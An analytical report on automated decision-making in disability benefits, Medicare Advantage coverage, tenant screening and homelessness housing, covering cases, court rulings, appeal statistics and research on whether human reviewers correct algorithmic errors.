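A second Australian bill, the Securing the NDIS for Future Generations Bill 2026, would extend automation to the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for disabled people's support. It would let computer programs make "evaluative determinations", which require judgement as well as a check of the facts. A program can easily check whether an applicant is under 65, but it is much harder to specify in advance whether it is reasonable for the scheme to buy a particular child a communication device.

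Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* argues that some decisions should be difficult and that officials should make them case by case. The government might reply that officials disagree with each other too, as they did in aged care. That is a fair point about simple and common requests, but it is weaker for rare disabilities, because a program has few similar cases to learn from and a rule-maker is unlikely to have thought of them.

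In mid-2026 a Senate committee recommended that parliament pass the bill, with an implementation plan and further clarification, according to Ability News. The Coalition thought the bill was badly prepared, the Greens wanted it withdrawn, and Pocock wanted more scrutiny. The experience in aged care suggests that, before any such power is used, it should be clear whether the official who hears an appeal can reach a different judgement or can only correct the data and rerun the program.

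### Arkansas and Idaho

American courts dealt with similar formulas a decade earlier. In Arkansas, nurses decided how many hours of home care a disabled person on Medicaid should get until 2016, when the state began using an algorithm instead. A nurse still asked a long list of questions, but the algorithm used about 60 of the answers to place the person in a group with a fixed number of hours. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32.

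The letters listed people's new hours but not the answers that had caused the cut, so someone whose health hadn't changed couldn't tell why she was losing care. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), a federal judge held that the notices explained too little and barred the state from cutting the plaintiffs' hours without better notices.

The lawsuits also exposed mistakes that individual patients could hardly have found. The software did not handle diabetes properly, and it coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which affected hundreds of people. In a separate state court case brought by Bradley Ledgerwood and others, a judge ruled in 2018 that Arkansas had adopted the method without properly telling the public, and ordered the state to stop using it. The ruling concerned how governments make rules and did not forbid algorithms, so Arkansas could adopt another method for allocating care, which it soon did.

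Idaho used a formula to set yearly budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When some budgets fell sharply in 2011, the state did not explain why in its notices and at first treated the formula as a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped the cuts until the state sent people proper explanations.

Once the plaintiffs' experts could examine the formula, they found serious faults in it. The state had built it from a small set of past records after discarding about two-thirds of them as incomplete or unreliable. In 2016 the trial judge ruled that the budgets were arbitrary and violated due process. He required the state to fix the formula, test it regularly, and ensure that people who could not manage an appeal alone had someone suitable to help them.

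Even a well-written letter is of little use to someone who can't read it, and many people who need home care have dementia or an intellectual disability. The Idaho case shows that a good explanation can also reveal flaws that an individual appeal might miss. A claimant could have disputed her own budget for years without learning that the state had thrown away most of its data.

A patient whose private insurer uses an algorithm can't bring cases like these. She has to rely on her contract, insurance law or the rules of a public programme that the insurer works for.

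### When an insurer predicts the day a patient will leave

Many older Americans get their Medicare cover from private insurers, through Medicare Advantage plans. Some of these insurers have used nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital by comparing her with millions of earlier patients. The estimate can help a family prepare for a discharge, but there is a dispute over whether insurers treated it as a limit on the patient's stay.

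Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing-home care after a few weeks, although his family says he was still too weak to go home. The family paid about $150,000 for his care over the following year. In 2023 his estate and other patients sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it overrode doctors using nH Predict, a tool that predicts how long patients will stay. In the month they sued, STAT, an American health-news outlet, reported that managers had told staff to keep stays within 1 per cent of the length the tool predicted.

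UnitedHealth says that the tool only guides staff and does not make coverage decisions. That defence is weak if the report about the 1 per cent target is accurate. If the tool predicts 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours, so an employee who followed the target could hardly let a patient's actual recovery affect the date.

In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrode them. He let the patients continue with claims that UnitedHealth had broken its contract and failed to act in good faith. UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions, so a court could consider whether the company had kept that promise. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true.

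Medicare already gives these patients a notice and a fast appeal. The nursing home must give the patient written notice at least two days before the insurer stops paying, and the patient can appeal to an independent reviewer. The insurer has to send a detailed explanation only after the patient appeals. Neither document has to name the software or give its prediction. Few Medicare Advantage patients appeal refusals of care, although most who appeal succeed.

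Two days is very little time for someone recovering from a broken leg. If she appeals and loses, she may owe the nursing home for the days she spent there. Federal officials told insurers in 2024 that they cannot end coverage based on a predicted length of stay alone and must look at the patient's own condition. A patient who never sees the prediction will struggle to tell whether her insurer complied.

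### Laws that require a clinician to refuse

Several states have responded with laws on who may refuse care. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a doctor or another qualified professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Any software involved must consider the patient's own medical history and may not rely solely on group data. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each such refusal personally and use independent judgement. Texas went further in 2025 and barred reviewers from using an automated system to make a refusal, even in part.

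These state laws leave out many people with insurance. Most Americans insured through work belong to plans that their employer pays for directly, and federal law largely keeps states from regulating those plans. Federal rules also displace most state insurance law in Medicare Advantage, so California's law would not have helped Gene Lokken even if he had lived there.

A doctor may also sign a refusal after little or no review. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer had selected the claims, and the doctors signed them in batches. Arizona's requirement for individual review is meant to prevent this. To enforce it, a regulator would need to know how long doctors spent on each claim and whether they opened the patient's records.

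The state laws are mostly designed to put a clinician in charge of the decision, and do less to inform patients about the software. California requires insurers to describe their tools in written policies, which is similar to having a public register. A patient who is refused can know that a doctor was legally responsible without knowing that an algorithm recommended the refusal.

### Contractors who share the savings

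Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, used to require approval before treatment for very few services. In January 2026 it began a six-year trial called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI to help review approval requests for selected treatments, including skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and some knee surgery. Doctors can skip the request, but a contractor will then check the claim before Medicare pays.

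The government chose these treatments because it thinks they are prone to waste or fraud, and some can harm patients who don't need them. It left out emergency care. It says licensed clinicians, not software, make every decision to refuse a request, and that doctors can correct and resubmit requests as often as they like. It can also audit contractors and reduce their pay if they perform badly.

Critics, including many doctors and members of Congress, object to the contractors each receiving a share of the spending that their reviews prevent. If a contractor's share were 10 per cent, refusing a $20,000 nerve stimulator could earn the company $2,000, while approving it would earn nothing. The clinician who signs the refusal works for that company or on its behalf.

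Whether the government's safeguards could outweigh this incentive depends on the amounts. A small deduction for poor service would do little to offset $2,000 for each refusal. Taking the money back, with a penalty, whenever a refusal proved wrong would do much more. The government could also have other clinicians review a random sample of the refused cases without telling them the contractor's decisions. If they would approve a large share, the public would know that a licensed clinician was not enough of a safeguard.

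An early refusal under WISeR is also hard for a patient to appeal. Under Medicare's rules it is not yet a formal decision on a claim, so the doctor can only resubmit the request. To reach the ordinary appeals process, the patient would have to get the treatment, wait for Medicare to refuse the bill, and then challenge that refusal. This isn't practical for someone who can't risk a $20,000 bill.

### Who should tell the patient?

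Pew's questions covered health-care providers but not insurers. The closest evidence is the Rutgers question about companies' decisions on customers, where most people wanted disclosure. Patients who want to know whether AI booked their appointment would probably also want to know whether it helped to end their nursing care. A pollster could test this by adding "decide whether your insurance will pay" to Pew's list.

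A doctor may not know whether software suggested a refusal, although patients may also assume that their doctor would. Like the patient, the doctor may be told only that the treatment was not medically necessary. The duty to tell the patient therefore has to fall on whoever ran the software. A useful notice to Gene Lokken's family might have given the date the tool predicted, the name of the clinician who agreed with it, and what that clinician found in his records to show that he was ready to go home.

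## How do notice and appeal work in housing decisions?

An American landlord who rejects an applicant because of a screening report must say so and name the company that supplied it. The applicant can have mistakes in the report corrected, but no general federal law requires a private landlord to reconsider. Public bodies that rank homeless people for housing sometimes let staff depart from a score, but homes are so scarce that moving one person up the list can mean that someone else misses out. There is less evidence on housing than on benefits or health care. Much of what the public knows about tenant-screening scores comes from one lawsuit that never reached trial and from surveys by campaign groups.

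### From application to refusal

In early 2021 Mary Louis applied for a flat in Malden, Massachusetts. She had a housing voucher, a subsidy that a public housing authority pays directly to the landlord, and it covered about 69 per cent of her rent. The company that managed the flats screened applicants with a score from SafeRent Solutions. The *Amended Complaint* (2022), which sets out Louis's side of the later lawsuit, describes how the screening works.

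SafeRent collects an applicant's credit records, bankruptcies, overdue debts and eviction history, and uses a formula to turn them into a score between 200 and 800. The landlord chooses a minimum score beforehand, with SafeRent's advice. A landlord might accept everyone above 500, ask for a larger deposit from people between 450 and 499, and refuse the rest. According to the complaint, the landlord gets the score and a recommendation but not the detailed records behind them. One property manager wrote of rejected applicants, "We do not know why they were denied".

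Mistakes can enter when a tenant screening company first searches court records. The CFPB (2022), the federal regulator for consumer finance, found that most of these companies appear to rely on automated searches, because checking by hand can cost seven times as much. They generally check by hand only after a dispute or when a landlord asks. Even an accurate record can mislead if it doesn't make clear how the case ended. *Populist Candidates Need More Tech Policy* (Hassard and McElroy, 2026) cites a study of 3.6 million eviction records in which about 22 per cent were ambiguous on this point.

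Louis objected mainly that the formula ignored her voucher. If the rent was $1,500, the voucher would pay $1,035 and she would owe $465, but the formula judged her as if she had to pay the full amount. A landlord could still worry about the $465, or about damage to the flat, but old debts are much weaker evidence about a tenant when the government pays most of her rent.

She needed a score of at least 443, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI. In May 2021 the manager emailed to say that her score was too low.

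### What the notice leaves out

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law from 1970, requires a landlord to give an applicant an adverse-decision notice whenever a screening report contributes to a refusal or to worse terms, such as a larger deposit. The notice must include the screening company's name and contact details, and a statement that the company did not make the decision and can't explain it. It must also describe the applicant's right to request a free copy of her report within 60 days and her right to dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete in it.

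The landlord doesn't have to tell a rejected applicant its minimum score or which record counted against her. If it used an ordinary credit score, it must give her the number, but the Act defines credit scores by their use in lending, so this requirement may not cover tenant scores. The screening company can also leave risk scores out of the copy of her file it sends her. She could therefore receive a lawful notice and a full list of her debts without learning how close she was to being accepted.

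The notice can also leave an applicant going back and forth between the manager and the screening company. The manager's email told Louis to contact the screening company with any questions, but under the Act that company did not make the decision. When she went back to the manager, it said it could not override the company's result. In the EU, the SCHUFA ruling addresses a similar gap by treating a decisive score as a decision in itself.

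The email named SafeRent's score as the reason. But Louis told the housing magazine Shelterforce (2025) that she understood that the refusal hadn't been a personal decision only months later, when a lawyer explained it. She may have read the name of the service without realising how much the decision had depended on its score.

### Correcting a record and reconsidering a refusal

The right to dispute a report helps someone whose file contains a stranger's eviction. The screening company normally has 30 days to investigate and must delete whatever it can't verify. If she asks, it must also inform any landlord who received the report in the previous six months of the deletion. But the landlord doesn't have to reconsider her application or keep the flat empty in the meantime.

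The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group whose lawyers also represented Louis, reports that respondents to its survey said landlords ignored disputes and refused people anyway. This doesn't show how often it happens across the market, but one would expect it when the company that has to correct errors isn't the one that decides whether to let the flat.

Correcting her file would not have helped Louis, because her objection didn't depend on any error in it. She thought her debts were a poor guide to whether she would pay rent, and her references showed that she had paid on time or early for 16 years. When Rohit Chopra, then the CFPB's director, spoke up for renters in 2023, he described a right to know about a report and "to challenge false information" (RegReport, 2023), but Louis needed someone to weigh true information differently.

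The applicant emailed to offer references one morning in July. Four minutes later, she received a reply: "we do not accept appeals and cannot override the outcome of the Tenant Screening." It said she could apply again when she felt the result would be different. She took a flat that cost $200 a month more.

Monica Douglas, the other tenant in the lawsuit, applied to a different management company that used the same scores. Her record included an eviction, which she said happened because her landlord wanted the flat for a relative. Her first appeal failed, but the company accepted her after a local housing group helped her write a second. Landlords can therefore overrule a SafeRent score. But Douglas had already explained the eviction in her first appeal, so her success may have depended on the housing group's support. She also spent about four more months in a building she had wanted to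 leave after a shooting there.

Landlords have a good reason for refusing to make exceptions, because a manager who can make them may favour applicants who resemble her, and a fixed cut-off prevents that. A landlord could reduce this risk by recording the reason for each exception and comparing the results by race. Cost is a weaker reason, at least for large landlords. RealPage, another screening firm, advertised average savings of $31 per flat per year, according to ProPublica. In a building of 200 flats that would be $6,200, enough for about 200 hours of reading references at $30 an hour.

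### What the SafeRent settlement changed

Louis and Douglas sued in May 2022. They argued that SafeRent's scores had a disparate impact, meaning that a practice harms one racial group more than others without a good enough reason, even if nobody intended it. Black and Hispanic people have lower credit scores on average, and the formula did not count vouchers, which would have made those scores less relevant.

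SafeRent replied that landlords make the decisions, Fortune (2024) reported. In July 2023 the judge let the housing-discrimination claims proceed against both SafeRent and the management company. According to Cohen Milstein's *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, a summary by the tenants' lawyers, she held that the tenants had adequately alleged that landlords relied solely on the score. She did not decide whether the allegation was true.

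SafeRent then settled without admitting fault. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) caps SafeRent's payments at $2.275 million, of which up to $1.1 million could go to the lawyers. For five years, starting no later than March 2025, SafeRent must change what it sends to landlords. Landlords who use its model for affordable housing get the underlying records without a score or a recommendation. Landlords who use its other models get a score only if they certify that the applicant has no voucher. SafeRent can resume scoring voucher holders if an outside body such as the National Fair Housing Alliance finds the score valid for them.

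The agreement gives nobody a right to appeal. Instead, it is meant to put human judgement at the start, because a manager who gets no recommendation has to read the records. That could help voucher holders more than an appeal would, since they wouldn't lose weeks contesting a refusal. But SafeRent may still pass on another company's ordinary credit score, and a manager in a hurry could apply a cut-off to it. Applicants without vouchers still get a SafeRent score and may face a landlord that refuses to reconsider. Colorado's new law covers residential leases and will let some of them ask for a human review.

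### Federal guidance since 2024

In April 2024 the federal housing department, HUD, came close to recommending what Louis had asked for. Its non-binding guidance advised landlords to screen only for things that matter to a tenancy, explain refusals in detail, and let applicants dispute a record's relevance as well as its accuracy (HUD, 2024).

HUD has since withdrawn much of its other fair housing guidance. *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents* (2026) lists eight documents, including guidance on online housing adverts issued the same day as the screening guidance. *HUD Publishes Federal Register Notice Announcing Withdrawal of Additional Agency Guidance Documents* (Williams, 2026) reports that a July notice withdrew 13 more. Neither list includes the screening guidance, so it may still stand, but a landlord would be unwise to assume that HUD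 will act on it. According to Mondaq, HUD now urges owners of federally assisted housing to make full use of their powers to screen applicants.

HUD also proposed in January 2026 to delete its rules on disparate impact, the basis of Louis's claim. The proposal was still pending in August, when HUD (2026) proposed to remove similar rules for recipients of its funding. Tenants could still sue, because the Supreme Court accepted such claims in 2015 (National Law Review, *HUD Proposes Changes to Its Implementation of the Fair Housing Act*, 2026), but they would no longer have HUD's three-step test to rely on. Fourteen state attorneys general have promised to keep enforcing civil-rights protections in housing (Smith, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, 2026). The notice required by the Fair Credit Reporting Act doesn't depend on any of this,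 because Congress wrote it into law.

### What renters think

The best-known poll is a May 2024 survey of 2,022 US adults for Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation. Consumer Reports' *Majority of Americans are Uncomfortable with AI in Employment, Housing, Healthcare Decisions* gives the main result in its title. Nearly 40 per cent were "very uncomfortable" with landlords using AI to screen tenants, according to Futurism's *Who would possibly want to have AI making banking and rental decisions*. Futurism also reports that 91 per cent would want a way to correct wrong data, but that question may have been about job applications.

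The poll covered homeowners as well as renters, so its results may not reflect renters' views. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, benefit claimants were more reluctant to accept AI than other people expected, and renters might differ from owners in a similar way. The 2026 surveys by Pew and Rutgers don't show whether they do.

TechEquity, a campaign group, surveyed about 1,100 renters and 400 landlords in California, though mostly about their experiences. TechEquity (2025) reports that 57.5 per cent of the landlords had received reports with an AI-generated score or recommendation, while TechEquity (2024) put the figure at "almost two-thirds". Only 3 per cent of renters could name the company that had screened them. Many of the others had presumably been accepted and so had no right to a notice, but renters who don't know which company holds their file can't check it before they apply for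 their next flat.

Housing also has no equivalent of Michigan's recheck of its fraud findings or Australia's count of aged-care reviews. Without figures on how many rejected tenants ask a landlord to reconsider, and how many succeed, it is unclear whether Louis's experience or Douglas's is more typical.

### A score for homelessness

*The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (2025) explains that governments in the US and Canada require communities to use standard assessments when allocating help to homeless people. These assessments are meant to replace a first-come, first-served system. Many places adopted a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT, which scores single adults from 0 to 17. A higher score is supposed to mean that someone is more vulnerable, so, unlike in tenant screening, people need a high score to get a home.

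The points come from a person's answers about their life. *Discretionary Trees* (2023) used official records to build an imitation of the questionnaire. This version gives one point each for long-term homelessness, having used crisis services such as mental-health care, and having come from prison. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) reports that officials in Los Angeles recommended permanent supportive housing, a subsidised home with continuing help, for people who scored 12 or more. Those who scored 8 to 11 could get either that or rapid re-housing, which is usually temporary help with rent. People who scored 7 or less got only rapid re-housing.

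Suppose Dana scores 7 because she didn't want to tell a stranger about a stay in a psychiatric hospital. If mentioning it would have added a point, she lost the chance of a permanent home by not doing so. A caseworker who knows her could raise this at a case conference. In Los Angeles, staff at these conferences could decide that a score didn't reflect someone's real vulnerability.

A case conference would be less likely to reveal a bias across thousands of scores. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) reports that white people in Los Angeles tended to score higher than others and that the questionnaire did not measure vulnerability accurately. Dana couldn't have discovered this from her own result. The city's homelessness authority has since adopted a revised questionnaire and uses the score to decide who is eligible rather than to rank people. Small differences in score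 between eligible people should now matter less, but a biased question could still keep someone below the eligibility cutoff.

Another US county replaced its questionnaire with an algorithm that predicts how likely a person is to come to harm and scores the risk from 1 to 10. According to *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (2023), workers can use an alternative assessment if the score looks wrong, and in rare cases they can file a request for priority if neither score seems right. Both options depend on the worker, so an applicant whose caseworker is new, overloaded or unsympathetic may get neither.

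### Appeals when there are too few homes

That county was more than a thousand homes short each year. Suppose it has 10 homes and 100 people waiting, and Dana is 14th. She proves that the form missed her hospital stay and moves up to 8th. The person who was 10th is now 11th and doesn't get a home. Nobody tells him about her appeal, and he has no chance to show that his own form missed something too.

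Dana's appeal is still worth having if it makes the ranking fairer. Appeals do this reliably only if the people who appeal are the ones with the worst mistakes in their files. If they are mostly people with a determined caseworker or a charity to write the letter, as Douglas had, appeals could make the ranking less fair. The authority could guard against this by checking the files of everyone near the cut-off, say those ranked 5th to 20th, before it offers any homes, whether or not they appeal.

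It could also keep existing offers in place and give Dana the next suitable home. If two homes become free each week, everyone behind her waits about half a week longer, which is easier to justify than taking a home from one person. This works less well where many people on the list will never reach the top, because somebody at the end still goes without a home.

English law gives applicants for council housing a limited right to ask the council to review a decision about the facts it uses in allocating homes. A family could show that the council had recorded three bedrooms when their flat has two, and move into a higher priority band. They could not use the review to argue that overcrowding should count for more than medical need.

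A priority rule can affect an applicant more than any mistake in applying it. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026) argues that giving some groups priority when homes are very scarce inevitably leaves other groups worse off, and cites earlier research that found single men ranked last for housing help in North America. A single man whose form is correct has nothing to appeal. He could reasonably ask the authority to publish how long people in his position wait and how many are ever housed. This would help him decide whether to keep waiting and help voters judge whether the order is fair.

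## Does human review correct the machine's mistakes?

Reviewers change many of the decisions that people bring to them, but most people who get a refusal never ask for a review. The evidence is more mixed on officials who check a system's output before it takes effect. In experiments, some people followed wrong advice from a computer, but in several field studies caseworkers corrected or ignored bad scores. Review seems most useful when the reviewer has information the system lacked, such as from a missing document or a conversation with the claimant.

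### How 1,000 wrong refusals shrink

Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people in a year. Each of them must get through five steps to have the refusal overturned on appeal. The shares below are assumptions, used only to show how the losses add up.

| Step | Assumed share who get through | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Learns of the refusal | 90% | 900 |
| Understands it well enough to see the mistake | Two-thirds | 600 |
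| Challenges it before the deadline | One-third | 200 |
| Reaches a reviewer | 90% | 180 |
| Gets a reviewer with the information and authority to change it, who does so | 70% | 126 |

The agency corrects 126 mistakes and leaves 874. Perfect reviewers would correct all 180 that reached them, 54 more. If two-thirds of people challenged the decision in time instead of one-third, the same reviewers would correct 252. On these assumptions, the agency would gain more by making appeals easier to start than by improving its reviewers. The opposite would be true if reviewers could change very little, as in Australia, where aged-care assessors cannot override their tool. Most additional appeals would then end with the original decision confirmed.

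### How many people appeal, and how many win?

Medicare Advantage insurers have to report what happens when a doctor asks them to approve a treatment in advance. KFF, an American health-policy research organisation, found in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part that year, or 7.7 per cent of the total. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of those. Insurers therefore reversed about 93 of every 1,000 refusals at least in part.

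A reversal doesn't prove that the insurer made a mistake. KFF notes that the doctor may have left a necessary document out of the first request. The figures also combine refusals that involved AI with those that did not, so they measure how often people appeal but not how often software gets a case wrong.

The reversal rate in 2025 was 67 per cent in Medicare Advantage, 47 per cent in privately managed Medicaid plans and 43 per cent in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The Medicare figure has not necessarily fallen, because the newer data cover only the largest insurers and leave out urgent requests. The rate may be higher in Medicare Advantage than in the other two programmes because only its cases go automatically to an independent reviewer when the insurer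 upholds its refusal. Federal inspectors have suggested that automatic review encourages insurers to look harder at the first appeal.

Britain's figures for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a disability benefit, follow claimants through each stage. Officials make these decisions after an assessment, so the figures are about how people use appeals, not about errors by AI. A claimant who disagrees must first ask the DWP to reconsider, and only then can she go to a tribunal. The department's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) covers 3.6 million initial decisions between January 2021 and December 2025. The approximate numbers for every 1,000 decisions are:

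| Stage | Per 1,000 initial decisions |
|---|---|
| Claimant asks for reconsideration | 200 |
| Department changes the award on reconsideration | 32 |
| Claimant appeals to the tribunal | 70 |
| Department gives way before the hearing | 13 |
| Tribunal overturns the decision at a hearing | 30 |

The department changed 16 per cent of the decisions it reconsidered, while tribunals overturned 65 per cent of those they heard. The tribunal's independence may explain some of this difference. But people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal to a tribunal after losing at reconsideration, and the tribunal may also have more evidence. Claimants may bring further evidence to the hearing, including oral evidence, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Ministry of Justice*.

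The department's experience suggests that new information matters a great deal. In 2019 its staff began contacting claimants for more evidence during reconsiderations. The share of reconsiderations that changed an award rose from 23 per cent that January to 39 per cent in December. Other changes that year may have contributed, but a phone call can plainly gather some of the information that a hearing would. Ruth's agency would have learned about the bank statement from one call to her.

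Appeals are also slow. In April 2026 the typical reconsideration of a new PIP claim took 43 days. Benefit cases that tribunals closed between April and June had been open for an average of 37 weeks, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). A claimant who waited that long at both stages would wait about ten months, and winning then would not undo an eviction in the meantime. Claimants won 60 per cent of hearings that quarter (67 per cent for PIP and 45 per cent for Universal Credit).

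### What about the people who never appeal?

People who appeal are not a random sample of those refused. They may have clearer cases, a more persistent doctor or a more expensive treatment at stake, so an 80.7 per cent success rate on appeal can't show that insurers get most refusals wrong.

Of every 1,000 Medicare Advantage refusals, 885 went without an appeal and insurers reversed 93 on appeal. If all 885 were right and all 93 reversals corrected real mistakes, insurers wrongly refused about 9 per cent. If the patients who did not appeal had cases as good as those of the patients who did, the figure would be about 81 per cent. The appeal data are consistent with both figures. If a fifth of the 885 refusals were wrong, insurers would have left 177 mistakes uncorrected, and appeals would have caught about a third of all mistakes.

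Comparing insurers doesn't settle the matter either. If only people with the strongest cases appealed, we would expect success rates to be highest where the smallest share of refusals is appealed. Yet Kaiser's members appealed 1.6 per cent of refusals and won 51 per cent of those appeals, both the lowest rates of any large insurer. But Kaiser mostly runs its own hospitals, so its refusals may differ from those of other insurers.

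An insurer or agency could estimate how often its unappealed refusals are wrong by having independent reviewers decide a random sample of 400 afresh. If they found mistakes in 20 per cent, the true rate would probably lie between 16 and 24 per cent. Michigan learned how often MiDAS was wrong by rechecking its fraud findings, including those against people who had never appealed.

### Why an official may let a wrong score stand

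Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's output too much and to look less hard for evidence against it. Ruth's caseworker would show it if he suspended her because of the score of 83, despite the bank statement in her file. He would also show it if he missed an obvious mistake in someone else's claim because the model had not flagged it.

In an experiment described in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the public followed incorrect AI advice in 9 per cent of trials. Cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did so in 3.9 per cent. Training may explain the difference, but so may the way the academy selects its cadets. The experiment did not test whether people overlook problems that the AI fails to mention.

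The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled material with help from AI. Participants corrected fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions when corrections took extra effort, and when they viewed AI favourably.

A benefits agency can create the same problem by requiring officials to explain every disagreement with the software. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a tool that makes recommendations to caseworkers about benefits. According to the public register, the caseworker makes the final decision. One participant objected that the register can't show the conditions in which caseworkers decide, such as whether they are short of time or have to write a justification for quality checkers whenever they depart from the recommendation. If a caseworker can agree with one click but needs twenty minutes to disagree,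 some wrong recommendations will stand because the caseworker doesn't have time to challenge them.

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but took notice of extreme ones. A wrong score might therefore do little harm at 50 but could shape the whole discussion at 95, and every file in the queue at Ruth's agency has a high score.

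### When officials depart from the score

Officials who disagree with the system can make the result better or worse. In Kentucky, a bail reform gave judges a recommended default based on risk scores. Judges overrode it in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screened reports of child neglect and abuse narrowed the gap between the shares of Black and white children referred for investigation to 9 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the algorithm alone. Another study of child-welfare screening found that staff were less likely to follow the algorithm when it displayed an incorrect score, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

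Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) review these findings from earlier research in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* and report their own field experiment. They built two models to predict whether a selective American university would admit an applicant. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave different scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, to more than 70 per cent of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see.

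Showing officers the higher score barely changed an applicant's chance of admission, even when the models disagreed widely. This is good evidence that experts don't always copy the score they are shown. It doesn't show that they corrected errors, because they might have treated both scores as unimportant, and there is no agreed right answer about whom a university should admit. The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university never used the score to advance or reject anyone automatically. By contrast, Ruth's caseworker has only seven and a half minutes, and he has her file only because of the score.

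*Better Together?* (2025) reports a randomised trial in child protection and concludes that human oversight of an algorithm can make decisions fairer and more efficient. One likely reason is that social workers know things about a family that are missing from the algorithm's data. A benefits official who reads only the score and a summary lacks this extra knowledge.

### Ben Green's case against relying on oversight

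The best-known critique of these safeguards is Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues there is little evidence that any of these approaches works.

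An organization can avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding an official who approves everything. A right to request human review afterwards puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use it. Green also doubts each of the usual ways to make human involvement meaningful. Judges already have the authority to depart from risk scores and often use it badly. Explanations are supposed to help officials spot errors, but in some experiments they made people trust wrong recommendations more. Training and instructions to check the system have reduced automation bias without removing it.

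The reviewer's job also contains a contradiction. An agency often buys a model because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to catch its bad predictions.

Green's second objection is that a human check can make a poor system look safe and shift the blame when it fails. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a faulty facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to use such a system should answer for it.

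Much of this evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, but benefit appeals are often about facts. Ruth's reviewer would only have to check her bank statement, not predict better than the model. Green's argument therefore applies more strongly to the caseworker who approves scores before payments stop than to the reviewer who later receives new evidence. The field studies since 2021 also weaken the claim that officials nearly always make things worse.

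Green would require an agency to justify a high-stakes system in writing, with evidence that staff can oversee it, and to get public approval before using it. This could have stopped some of the worst systems before they harmed anyone. But even an approved system would sometimes lose a document, so claimants would still need a way to appeal.

### What makes review more than a signature?

A reviewer should be independent of whoever made the first decision, since few people like to admit that they or their manager got it wrong. The reviewer should also be independent of the software. If Ruth's reviewer starts from the summary that omitted her bank statement, he may repeat the caseworker's mistake even if he has no connection to the caseworker.

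Access to the evidence is of little use to a reviewer who has no time to read it. Sztandar-Sztanderska argues in *How Context Matters* that research on welfare staff has concentrated on their mental shortcuts and neglected their working conditions. Even a well-trained reviewer may accept the computer's output if the agency gives him sixty appeals a day.

The reviewer must also be able to change the result and make the change take effect. A note on Ruth's file that the suspension was regrettable would not restore her payment. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) proposes a scale for appeals that takes this into account. A merely formal appeal scores 0, and one that leaves the burden and costs with the recipient scores 1. An effective appeal scores 2 if penalties stop during the review, and 3 if the state also bears the costs of its errors. An appeal that Ruth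 won after months without money might score only 1.

The agency should record how often reviewers change decisions, and why. The same study uses the rate at which staff reject recommendations to judge whether oversight is merely nominal. The rate is a useful warning sign but a poor target, since a careless official could meet a target of, say, 10 per cent by overriding cases at random.

An agency could test human review directly by slipping files with known mistakes into the queue and counting how many the officials catch. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, used a similar method with education experts. They attached a deliberately wrong mark to identical student work, and varied whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient and whether it was labelled as coming from a human or an AI. A benefits agency could do the same with invented claims.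 If officials corrected a wrong recommendation labelled as a colleague's but accepted the same one labelled as a model's, the agency would have found automation bias among its officials.

It would also need to act on the results. Digital Government Hub's *Rethinking the Loop* describes a report that calls for adequate resources, clear interfaces and organised ways for staff to give feedback, starting when a system is designed. A caseworker who finds the same fault in thirty files should be able to get the system fixed instead of having to correct each file separately.

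### When software writes the appeal, or reads it

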